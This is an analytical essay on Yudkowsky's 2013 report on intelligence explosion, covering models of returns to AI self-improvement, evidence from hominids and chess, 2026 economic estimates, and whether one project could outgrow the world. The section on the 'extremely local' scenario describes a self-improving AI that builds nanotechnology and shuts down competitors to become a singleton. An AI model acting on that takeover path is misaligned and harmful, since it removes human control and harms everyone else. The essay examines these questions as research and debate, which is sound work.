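Yudkowsky illustrated the point with deliberately naive arithmetic. Suppose that human engineers, who always think at the same speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now suppose that the engineers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months.

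| Doubling | Engineers' speed | Working time needed | Calendar time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 2× | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3rd | 4× | 18 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 4th | 8× | 18 months | 2.25 months | 33.75 months |
| 10th | 512× | 18 months | about 1 day | just under 36 months |

Each calendar time is half the one before, so the infinite series sums to 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months. Computers would therefore become infinitely fast three years after the start.

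The table lets the engineers speed up only when a doubling is complete. Yudkowsky also gave a smooth version, in which every small gain speeds them up at once. Let v be the speed of computers, starting at 1, and let s be the working time that the engineers have experienced. Then Moore's Law gives dv/ds = k · v, where k is ln 2 / 18 per month, and the engineers' clock runs at ds/dt = v. Together these give

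dv/dt = k · v², and so v = 1 / (1 − k · t)

This goes to infinity at t = 1/k, or about 26 months. With human engineers, the exponent on the right-hand side would be 1 rather than 2, and v would grow exponentially forever.

Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure. He thought the example contained "an important hint" that research should go much faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. How strongly the example supports this depends on its assumptions.

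The assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking does not match history. Yudkowsky noted elsewhere in the report that Intel had spent exponentially more researcher-hours on each generation of chips, though he also said that computing power had doubled faster than the investment behind it. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much thinking as the last, while the engineers become twice as fast, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doublings then take 72 months in total instead of 36, and the runaway still happens. It would not happen if the thinking required at least doubled each time.

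In Yudkowsky's example, the old doublings came from minds that did not change. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a blog post published on 1 May 2013, objected that although human DNA may have stayed the same over the last century, engineers had gained better education, software and networks, so past progress already included a good deal of feedback from computers to the people who designed them. This is correct, and it means that the 18-month doubling time was never the pace of unaided human thought. It also makes the break between the human and machine periods less sharp than the example suggests. But no engineer in those years could think twice as fast because a new chip had come out, so the difference Yudkowsky was pointing to remains.

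The argument depends most on the assumption that nothing has to wait for the physical world. Suppose that half of the first 18 months goes on building factories and running experiments, which a faster mind cannot speed up. The doublings then take 18, 13.5, 11.25 and about 10.1 months, and never less than 9. Computers improve up to twice as fast as before, but still along an ordinary exponential curve, which looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than like a foom. Later in the report, Yudkowsky granted that doubling the speed of all astronomers might only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He answered that a fast mind would put its effort into whatever was holding it back, and that most laboratories close at night, which implies that the bottleneck is their researchers rather than their equipment.

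By 2013, the assumption that faster chips mean faster thinking had largely stopped being true. Yudkowsky pointed out that the speed at which a processor carries out one step after another had barely risen since 2004. Newer chips could do more things at once, but this would help an AI chip designer only to the extent that it could divide up its thinking.

Yudkowsky had given up the idea behind his example as a forecast, writing that he no longer thought Moore's Law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and he thought an AI would spread onto existing computers rather than wait for new factories. The example therefore supports the claim that nobody should extend the old curve unchanged, but it provides very little evidence about how fast an AI would improve.

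### What the two men left unanswered

The Lucas critique was a good argument to use against Hanson, who had asked for concepts that a research community had tested on real problems. It came from economics and had become famous by explaining a real failure. But it shows only that a curve may move when its causes change. To say which way the Phillips curve would move and how far, economists needed a model of what workers and employers expected. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no such model of minds. He thought faster, larger and better-designed brains all pointed "way up", and that his account made only vague, qualitative predictions.

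Yudkowsky aimed the critique at Hanson's work on emulations. Hanson had built a formal model of an economy in which computers can run copies of human minds, and it gave a doubling time of months. In this model, computers could add workers but not make them smarter. Yudkowsky argued that computing power would be better used to run faster, larger or better-designed minds than more of the same, so Hanson's estimate of growth had to be too low. Hanson read a draft of the report and replied that leaving these effects out of a model did not mean he thought them negligible, and that a model usually cannot include every important factor. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that this omission had biased the result in a predictable direction. He was right that a better mind is worth more than an extra one. He had less reason to be sure that the overall estimate was too low, because the physical delays he discussed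 would slow growth.

Yudkowsky also complained that people who reason from a reference class claim to know too much. He did not think Hanson could know that the next growth mode would double the economy in between a month and a year, though he immediately warned that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious kind of argument. Hanson's own record supports Yudkowsky's doubt. That range came from a 1998 paper, and in 2008 Hanson used the same analysis to estimate a week to a month, so the two ranges share only the one-month endpoint. But Yudkowsky was also responding to Hanson's earlier arguments. In this part of the report he quoted two posts from 2008 and wrote of people who "stake their all on a single preferred reference class", which Hanson had denied doing in February. He did not discuss Hanson's count of dozens of factors and three jumps, or his claim that the jumps came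 from better sharing. The Lucas critique is a much weaker objection to that claim, because the claim is about causes rather than the shape of a curve.

Hanson had not answered the argument Yudkowsky had been making since 2008. He counted the power to redesign minds as one factor among dozens. The factors behind farming, science and industry all worked through human brains whose basic design stayed the same. A factor that changes the brain itself may not belong in the same count, and if it doesn't, the rarity of past jumps is weak evidence about it. Of Hanson's three jumps, only the arrival of humans changed the minds themselves, and by his own account the winners shared least in that jump. Hanson read it as the start of a trend towards equal gains. Yudkowsky thought it was the closest of the three to what a self-improving AI would do. Three events are too few to show which of them was right.

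## Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the returns to self-improvement

Yudkowsky offered *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report of about 40,000 words, as a more coherent successor to the 2008 debate. Apart from about ten pages on the Lucas critique, most of the report concerns what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, the further improvement a mind gets from using its improved ability to improve itself. MIRI announced the report on 29 April 2013 in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, which presented the subject as an open problem in the institute's research program.

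I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 10% improvement in a machine's design ability leads to only another 5%, which leads to only 2.5% more, and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 20%. If each gain produces a larger one, improvement does not level off. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked whether a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

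Yudkowsky called the subject microeconomics because an AI would choose where to invest, as a firm does. An AI would look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, which cannot counteract a neutron-absorbing rod inserted among them.

### Returns below and above one

Yudkowsky returned to his 2008 example of the nuclear pile and added the matter of timing. The number k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first man-made critical pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases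 immediately, had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The same distinction applies to an AI. It benefits from a better algorithm as soon as it installs it, but a better chip must first be manufactured. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to have a prompt k far above one.

He introduced k without writing out the algebra, which is standard. If one unit of improvement yields k further units, and each of those yields k more, the total is

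1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), when k is below 1

If each round of improvement adds k times as much as the one before, the total is 2 when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9, and 100 when k = 0.99. At k = 1 every round adds the same amount, so the total has no limit, and above 1 the rounds get larger. An AI that falls just short of a runaway could therefore still become ten or a hundred times better than its makers left it. Yudkowsky's 2008 phrase "flatline or FOOM" barely allows for this case, though he could fairly answer that k must be quite close to 1 for the gain to be large.

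Yudkowsky described three positions in these terms. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most problems require exponentially more computing for steady gains in performance. In the report's formula for this case, an AI that spends w units of work on itself gains log(w), or log(w + log(w)) if it reinvests that gain. If w is a million and the logarithm is to base ten, the first gain is 6, and reinvesting it raises the gain to about 6.000003.

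In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. Any one AI contributes little compared with everyone else, so growth speeds up gradually everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", which was Yudkowsky's own view, an AI rewrites its software or obtains more computers and reinvests the gains faster than anyone could build a factory.

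### Growth that depends on ability

A fixed k assumes that every round of improvement pays as well as the last. Economists usually allow the payoff to change with the level reached, and write the speed of improvement as a power of current ability. Their version is a useful addition to Yudkowsky's, since it separates his three positions more sharply than k does:

dy/dt = c · y^p

Here y is ability, starting at 1, c sets the initial pace, and p says how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. For any p other than 1, the solution is

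y = [1 + (1 − p) · c · t]^(1/(1 − p))

The table takes c as 1 per year, so that ability starts out growing at the same rate in every row.

| Power p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Steady exponential growth |
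| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months | Ability becomes infinite after 24 months |

The three rows are hard to tell apart during the first year. When p is below 1, growth continues forever, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is above 1, the formula goes to infinity at a definite date, so in practice it stops applying once the system reaches a physical limit. The example of chip designers who run on their own chips has p = 2. In the report, Yudkowsky wrote it in the equivalent form y′ = e^y, where y is the logarithm of computing speed.

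The value of p need not stay constant. It could start above 1 and fall below it once a system has used up the easy improvements. Evidence about returns therefore has to come from the relevant part of the curve, and Yudkowsky's evidence came from brains, people and computer programs that had not redesigned themselves.

### Hominid brains

In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that evolution met no sharply diminishing returns on the way to the human brain. The report gives an economic version of the argument. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, the last unit of energy spent on the brain should bring about as much reproductive success as the last unit spent on the immune system, or else evolution would shift energy from one to the other. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, the brain would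 shrink and the body would keep the savings. In hominids brains grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky inferred that better brain design had raised the value of extra brain tissue. (Economists know the pattern as the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light.)

Yudkowsky also gave dates for his 2008 argument from the fossil record, with about 3.2 million years separating *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million separating *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He added that if returns had been falling sharply, chimpanzees should have nearly caught up by now.

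A rival reading is that selection for intelligence grew stronger once hominids competed mainly by thinking, so returns could have fallen while the record still looked smooth. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had very probably intensified, but he answered with a result from population genetics. A mutation with an advantage s has only a 2s chance of spreading through the species, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population. An advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000 takes about 875 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, the later ones would mostly have died out.

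This sets a minimum for how much each mutation helped its bearers reproduce, but it is weaker evidence of how much smarter each one made them. Yudkowsky noted that if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large reproductive advantage, while an AI trying to predict how proteins fold gets no such bonus for being slightly better. Competition among hominids to outwit one another may have had a similar effect, and we cannot tell from fossils how much of the advantage came from it.

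The evidence on brain size alone is weaker still. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and among humans, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, some of which may reflect childhood nutrition. Yudkowsky concluded that the fossils provide very little evidence about the actual return on a larger brain. He did think they refute the claim that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since five million years of progress needed only a fourfold increase in brain size. This is his firmest result from hominids, and it is much stronger evidence against the fizzle than for the explosion.

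To apply the evidence from human evolution to AI, Yudkowsky had to argue that engineers can match whatever evolution achieved, and with less effort. Evolution cannot plan, so it has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are useless, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. He wrote that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. If they did, he would suspect that they had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* by a different method that could not be taken any further, as chess programs had matched human players.

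### A gain that comes only once

Yudkowsky also discussed at length an interpretation in which humans' advantage over chimpanzees is not evidence about AI. Humans can pass on knowledge through language and chimpanzees cannot. On this interpretation, nearly the whole gap may come from crossing that threshold, which a species can do only once, and there may be no comparable threshold above the human level for an AI to cross. Hanson's 2011 explanation, that culture is beneficial only once it has enough support, was similar.

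Yudkowsky first answered that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold. AIs that could copy whole skills to one another would communicate far better than people, who have to talk. He then raised the counterargument that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, so perfect communication might add only modest gains. He answered this with the example of the printing press, which seemed to bring larger gains than writing, even though writing came first.

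He ended by saying that he could believe humans had crossed some such thresholds but was extremely sceptical that they had already crossed every large one. That is a reasonable judgment, but as he acknowledged, raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute it, because they would show the same run of one-time gains whether or not another was coming.

### Speed

Yudkowsky thought the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first was mostly time for discoveries to follow one another, which he called serial depth. Nobody can invent the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. A human neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons take part. If people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the longest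 possible conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor could perform a hundred trillion sequential steps in a day.

Yudkowsky argued that research also depends on doing steps in sequence, and cited as evidence that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce its chips twice as fast. Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested instead that Intel may sensibly wait because it expects to use other people's discoveries. Intel's behaviour fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence of how much a faster mind would gain.

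A fast mind would still have to wait for instruments and experiments. Yudkowsky conceded that building better instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and compared this delay to the delayed neutrons that slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. But he thought a single purely intellectual advance might avoid the delay. If an AI could work out how proteins fold, it could order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build machines of its own. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not the general superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, largely solved that prediction problem for single proteins in 2020. It was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and it left most of the work of building such machines undone.

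### Numbers of people

Yudkowsky took Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the World" as a sign of how badly human brains combine. Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, Kasparov had about 10^14 synapses and his opponents had about 10^18. The players could not copy a line of analysis from one head to a hundred others, as AIs might. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the World's discussions during the game, which substantially weakened the evidence.

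He relied more on the record of science. The number of scientists and papers had grown enormously, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He wrote that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He saw two charitable explanations. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields grow, or discoveries may have to come in sequence. He acknowledged that if either is true, an AI that copies itself would gain little more than a university gains by hiring.

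Yudkowsky preferred less kind explanations: old scientists have to retire before new ideas win, organisations have room for only a few people who feel that their work matters, and universities are better at producing PhDs than at producing scientists. None of these would apply to an AI. He admitted that this was "not really the author's field".

Much of the argument about returns depends on which explanation is right. Later evidence suggests that harder problems explain more than Yudkowsky thought. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how to judge whether AI systems are improving themselves, cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across many industries, products and firms. Because the pattern holds even inside companies with a strong reason to avoid waste, academic bureaucracy is unlikely to explain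 all of it. Progress can still speed up, as *From Grind to Grasp* points out, if the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work each step requires.

### Chess programs

The best measurements in Yudkowsky's report come from chess, and they include evidence both for and against a fizzle. When the same chess program runs on exponentially more computing power, it looks ahead a steadily increasing number of moves, and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises linearly. This is the pattern expected in a fizzle. But chess programs had also improved. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Rybka was about 500 points stronger, enough to score roughly 95% against an opponent of Deep Blue's strength, with a fifth of the computing power.

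As Yudkowsky argued, this history shows that software offers large gains when hardware alone does not. But human programmers made those gains, and by his own account they came fastest after people began to publish the programs' code. Hanson could have used the same history to argue that progress comes from sharing.

The chess record is also hard to interpret because Elo ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a curve that looks like poor returns in rating points is a respectable power law in odds. Calling returns "linear" means little without specifying the units, and nobody in 2013 had a unit for general intelligence.

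### The efficiency of human civilization

A simple estimate suggests that no AI project could compete with all of humanity. If seven billion people each have a hundred billion neurons, with a thousand synapses per neuron and a hundred firings per second, humanity performs about 10^26 operations per second.

Yudkowsky thought the usable figure was much lower. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists do not work on the problems that an AI would care about. Scientists also sleep, do paperwork, and spend years learning what others already know. Even at a moment of insight, a brain may use its neurons inefficiently on a task that evolution never prepared it for. A pocket calculator, for example, beats any person at multiplication. Yudkowsky did not put a number on most of these losses, but as an illustration, if one person in a thousand does research, one researcher in a hundred works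 on the relevant problem, and each spends a quarter of the time on it, the 10^26 falls to 2.5 × 10^20. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilization effectively applies to such a problem.

Yudkowsky expected Hanson to ask why AIs would not also have to spend most of their effort on earning a living. His answer assumed that one AI was well ahead of the rest and could earn money more cheaply than its rivals. The whole argument also assumes that an AI would not waste its own computing in comparable ways, such as on failed experiments. The argument makes a leading project's task look less hopeless than the first estimate suggests, but it cannot establish that any project could do it.

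### Better minds over more minds

From this evidence Yudkowsky drew a ranking of ways to spend a given amount of computing power:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky ranked adding more minds as the least valuable way to increase cognitive power and designing better minds as the most valuable. He placed larger minds and faster minds in between, in no particular order. He put speed above quantity because a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, while several slow ones cannot always do the work of a fast one. He made a similar argument for size, since ten processors that communicate poorly can never outdo one processor with the same total power. He also thought that researchers with brains four times as large would achieve more than four times as many ordinary researchers would. His main argument for better design was that no number of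 chimpanzees could replace one human scientist.

Yudkowsky called all this informal, with "considerable handwaving", and the evidence for his ranking has gaps. Nobody had ever enlarged a brain or sped one up. The chimpanzee comparison also combines differences in quality, size and language, so it does not establish which of them explains humans' greater abilities.

The ranking explains why he expected better algorithms to dominate an intelligence explosion. He wrote that progress in AI had come mostly from software, and that people usually did better with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. At Jane Street two years earlier, Hanson had said that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough for old methods.

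### What the report asked for

Yudkowsky left the size of the returns an open question. He asked people on every side to write their view as a curve showing how much ability a given investment produces, precisely enough that the historical record could refute some of the curves. Each curve would have to fit the facts about chess and hominids and others he collected, such as Intel's spending on research and the growth of published science, which doubled about every 27 years. He thought these facts described different parts of one complicated function, so it made no sense to pick one as the model for AI.

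Yudkowsky believed he could already refute one family of curves. He argued that if chips had been getting harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made less-than-exponential progress, but their progress was exponential. This argument leaves out growth in the number of engineers. In the standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995, exponential growth in the number of researchers produces exponential progress even when each step is harder than the last. As with the chip designers who run on their own chips, the outcome depends on whether the results grow faster than the effort.

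Yudkowsky's conclusion about chips still holds after the correction, because Intel's results grew faster than its spending. For other fields, the test has to be rerun with the right numbers, which economists have since begun to do for AI research.

### Models and estimates from 2025 and 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest answer so far to Yudkowsky's request. It connects algorithmic efficiency with capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level, so it doubles when reaching that level takes half as much computing power. Capability is how good the resulting system is. Better algorithms raise capability, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms.

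Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The elasticity around the whole loop plays the same role as the power p in the formula above. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people add more resources. At exactly 1, progress is exponential, and above 1 it speeds up by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

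Bloom's work implies that the elasticity is well below 1 in ordinary industries. Studies of past progress in software and AI reach the same answer when they leave out the help that AI itself gives. One of them is a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation. An acceleration therefore depends on the contribution of AI systems, and the condition for it is a product of three terms:

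(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has tripled each year, according to one widely used estimate. The number of researchers and the supply of chips have also each grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The last term is about 6.5 on this scale, so doubling efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points.

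The economists have almost no direct evidence for the middle term. The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For a rough comparison, they used Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff had reported that a later model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing.

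On these numbers the loop has 0.56 of the strength it needs to grow by itself. If the three terms stayed constant, AI's help would still have a large effect, in the long run making algorithmic progress about 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as it would be without that help.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues list several others, and substituting them one at a time gives the following results.

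| Estimate changed | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain observed per ECI point | Strength of loop (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, over all stages of training | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Workers become 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in a 2026 survey of technical staff | 15% | 2–4% | 0.14–0.28 |

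AI research falls either above the threshold or far below it, depending on which estimate is used. The tenfold estimate probably overstates the return to research because it must be paired with a matching figure for research effort, which has lately been growing faster than threefold, and faster growth in effort lowers the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI on internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Even so, the range of estimates is wide enough that the evidence fits either of Yudkowsky's two main outcomes, a loop that dies down or one that takes off.

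Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a second way to estimate the middle term, which quantifies Yudkowsky's ranking of quality over quantity. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more AI workers. The extra research effort per point is the underlying exponent, 0.15 to 0.3, multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. With an exponent of 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold only if that share were above half, and with 0.15 even the entire budget would not be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. This calculation suggests that an acceleration is further off than the survey of Anthropic's staff does, but the 2023 estimates combine two studies that used different tasks and models.

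Yudkowsky's expectation that algorithms would matter more than hardware fits the years since less well. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, against about threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Since the two multiply, algorithms account for a little over 40% of the combined growth. With the tenfold estimate, algorithms would contribute more than computation. But some algorithmic progress seems to help only at larger scales, so it might have been smaller without the extra chips. This does not directly test his prediction, which concerned an AI that rewrites itself too quickly to wait for new factories.

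The model also covers ways an acceleration could start and then stop. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, progress ends when that process costs nothing and the total cost has halved. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the apples within easy reach, which is the low-hanging-fruit argument for the fizzle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch AI by Phil Trammell, one of the nine economists, on how limits to doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research. Serial depth, which Yudkowsky had used as an argument for fast minds, is also a reason not to expect much from a very large number of them.

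In July 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, posted a note by two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (METR 2026). They described the estimates as very loose and meant as a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The link they were least sure of was how much algorithmic progress speeds up as systems become more capable.

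METR has also tried to measure a return directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's study of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 improvements, the contestants made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, a figure METR called very uncertain. Most of the hours went on ideas that failed, and AI agents had so far made only small contributions. The average doesn't show whether the last 1% took more work than the first, as a return curve would, but Yudkowsky's report lacked this kind of measurement.

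Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data, much as Yudkowsky asked theorists for return curves. They want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how companies divide research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to research, which for now is estimated from what employees say about their own productivity.

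## The 2013 report on whether one project could outgrow the world

High returns on self-improvement would make AI progress fast, but they would not necessarily give one project control of it. If every improvement soon reaches all the projects, they speed up together, which is roughly what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky discussed this problem briefly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Yudkowsky began by asking why no country has pulled further and further ahead of the others. Many models of growth assume that knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, which implies that the country that knows the most should keep extending its lead. He argued that this hasn't happened because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Hominids, by contrast,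 pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. If genes had spread freely between the species, hominid brains might have improved just as quickly without giving hominids a lead.

Yudkowsky gave no formula for the size of a lead, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Suppose that everyone's ability doubles at a steady rate, and that rivals follow the same path as the leader after a fixed delay. Then

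leader's advantage = 2^(delay / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Rivals' delay | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1 year | 5% |
| 1 month | 1 year | about 4,100 times |
| 1 month | 2 days | 5% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 128 times |

Faster growth turns a small lead into an enormous one only if rivals still take about as long to catch up as before. If copying speeds up along with everything else, the leader is no further ahead than a successful firm is today. Hanson expected copying to keep pace, and Yudkowsky expected it not to.

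### Two extremes

Yudkowsky described two opposite scenarios. In the extremely local one, there are few leading projects and they publish little, either to protect their profits, as hedge funds do, or out of caution, as when the physicist Leo Szilard did not immediately tell the world about fission chain reactions. One project finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that the others lack, and its AI starts to improve itself. The AI can spread onto more hardware while remaining a single mind with one set of goals. Its ability rises most steeply near the end, for example when it understands proteins well enough to build nanotechnology. By then, a competitor that had been seven days behind is so much weaker that the leader can shut it down. The result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that dominates the world.

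In the extremely global scenario there are many projects, and the techniques that work displace most of the others. The surviving AIs are similar enough to trade knowledge and code. Each gets most of its improvements from the other AIs and from published research, so the whole economy of AIs earns high returns but no part of it can take off alone. Selling an innovation is more profitable than keeping it, just as Stephen King does better by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by being its only reader. Large minds split into parts with their own goals because the parts cannot communicate quickly enough. No project gets far ahead of its competitors, so by the time one has solved 90% of the protein problem, another has already solved 88% of it.

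Yudkowsky noted that the features of each scenario need not occur together. The global scenario, for example, includes the political assumption that leading AIs neither destroy nor absorb those that fall behind. But projects could share all their research and still end up under one ruler if the strongest conquered the rest.

The global scenario describes Hanson's view better than the "intelligence combustion" that Yudkowsky attributed to him near the start of the report. In the combustion account, growth speeds up gradually, whereas Hanson expected a jump lasting a few years at most. The combustion account also makes the disagreement about the size of the returns, but Hanson could accept very high returns as long as they went to everyone.

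### When the returns are large enough

Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently high returns would produce a single winner almost regardless of everything else. He illustrated this with an extreme case that he did not find plausible, in which a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds later. The next project is very unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because keeping quiet for five seconds is worth far more.

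The example shows that high enough returns would let one project outgrow the world, but not that real returns are close to that level. It also assumes that the returns come from a project's own work. In the global scenario, an AI that stopped trading would lose most of its improvements, however high the returns were for the whole economy. To show that high returns would lead to a single winner, Yudkowsky needed to show that one project could achieve them by itself, which Hanson doubted.

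Yudkowsky expected something close to the local scenario mainly because he thought the returns would be large. He gave less weight to the differences between AI designs, which he had relied on heavily in 2008.

### Trading thoughts and code

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that two AIs that see an apple could end up thinking in different internal languages, even if the same programmers had built them on the same architecture. He thought such AIs might share what they had learned with a fair amount of work, but he found sharing between AIs of different designs "very hard to imagine". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also quotes his claim, from the same argument, that sharing would get harder as AIs grew more sophisticated and might not get easier again until after a takeoff had begun. It further quotes his claim that an AI can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to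 an AI written differently. So if a takeoff happened in a field as varied as AI was in 2008, he wrote, self-improvements would "definitely stay put".

Hanson had replied that the variety was a sign of a young technology. Inventions first appear in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. People find out what works, and once many use the same design, it becomes harder to use another. He expected AI to converge in the same way, which would make sharing easier.

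By 2013 Yudkowsky respected this argument as a reason to expect the variety to shrink. He also conceded that chess programs had "undeniably" improved faster once programmers published their code and shared improvements to their algorithms. Together, the two points had moved him "significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable". By the ecological scenario he meant the global one. (*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates this concession to the 2011 debate, but the passage it cites comes from the 2013 report.)

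Yudkowsky therefore softened his claim about code. In 2008 he was certain that improvements would stay where they arose if AI remained as varied as it was. In 2013 he accepted that the variety might not last and that sharing had already sped up progress in one field. He still expected a local takeoff. He also kept the claim about learned content, at least as a description of the AI of his day, since he wrote in the local scenario that relearning from a large dataset would be easier for an AI than importing another AI's knowledge. In this part of the report, he neither repeated nor withdrew the argument about the apple.

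The chess example gives Hanson limited support. Chess programs all do the same job, and people shared improvements in a form others could read, so the example is good evidence that techniques spread once designs are similar and programmers publish them. It provides little evidence about whether one AI could use what another has learned, and none about whether a self-improving AI would publish its methods. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that programmers could almost never get ready-made thoughts from others, because sharing algorithms is different from sharing thoughts.

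Several things that people could observe before any takeoff would favour one man or the other.

| Observation | Favours Yudkowsky | Favours Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Designs in use at leading projects | Remain very different as the systems become useful | Converge on a few, and then perhaps on one |
| Cost of reusing what another system has learned | Higher than the cost of learning it again from raw data | Lower than the cost of learning it again |
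| Effect of a better algorithm | Helps mainly the project that found it | Soon helps most other projects |
| Sharing as systems become more capable | Gets harder | Stays easy or gets easier |

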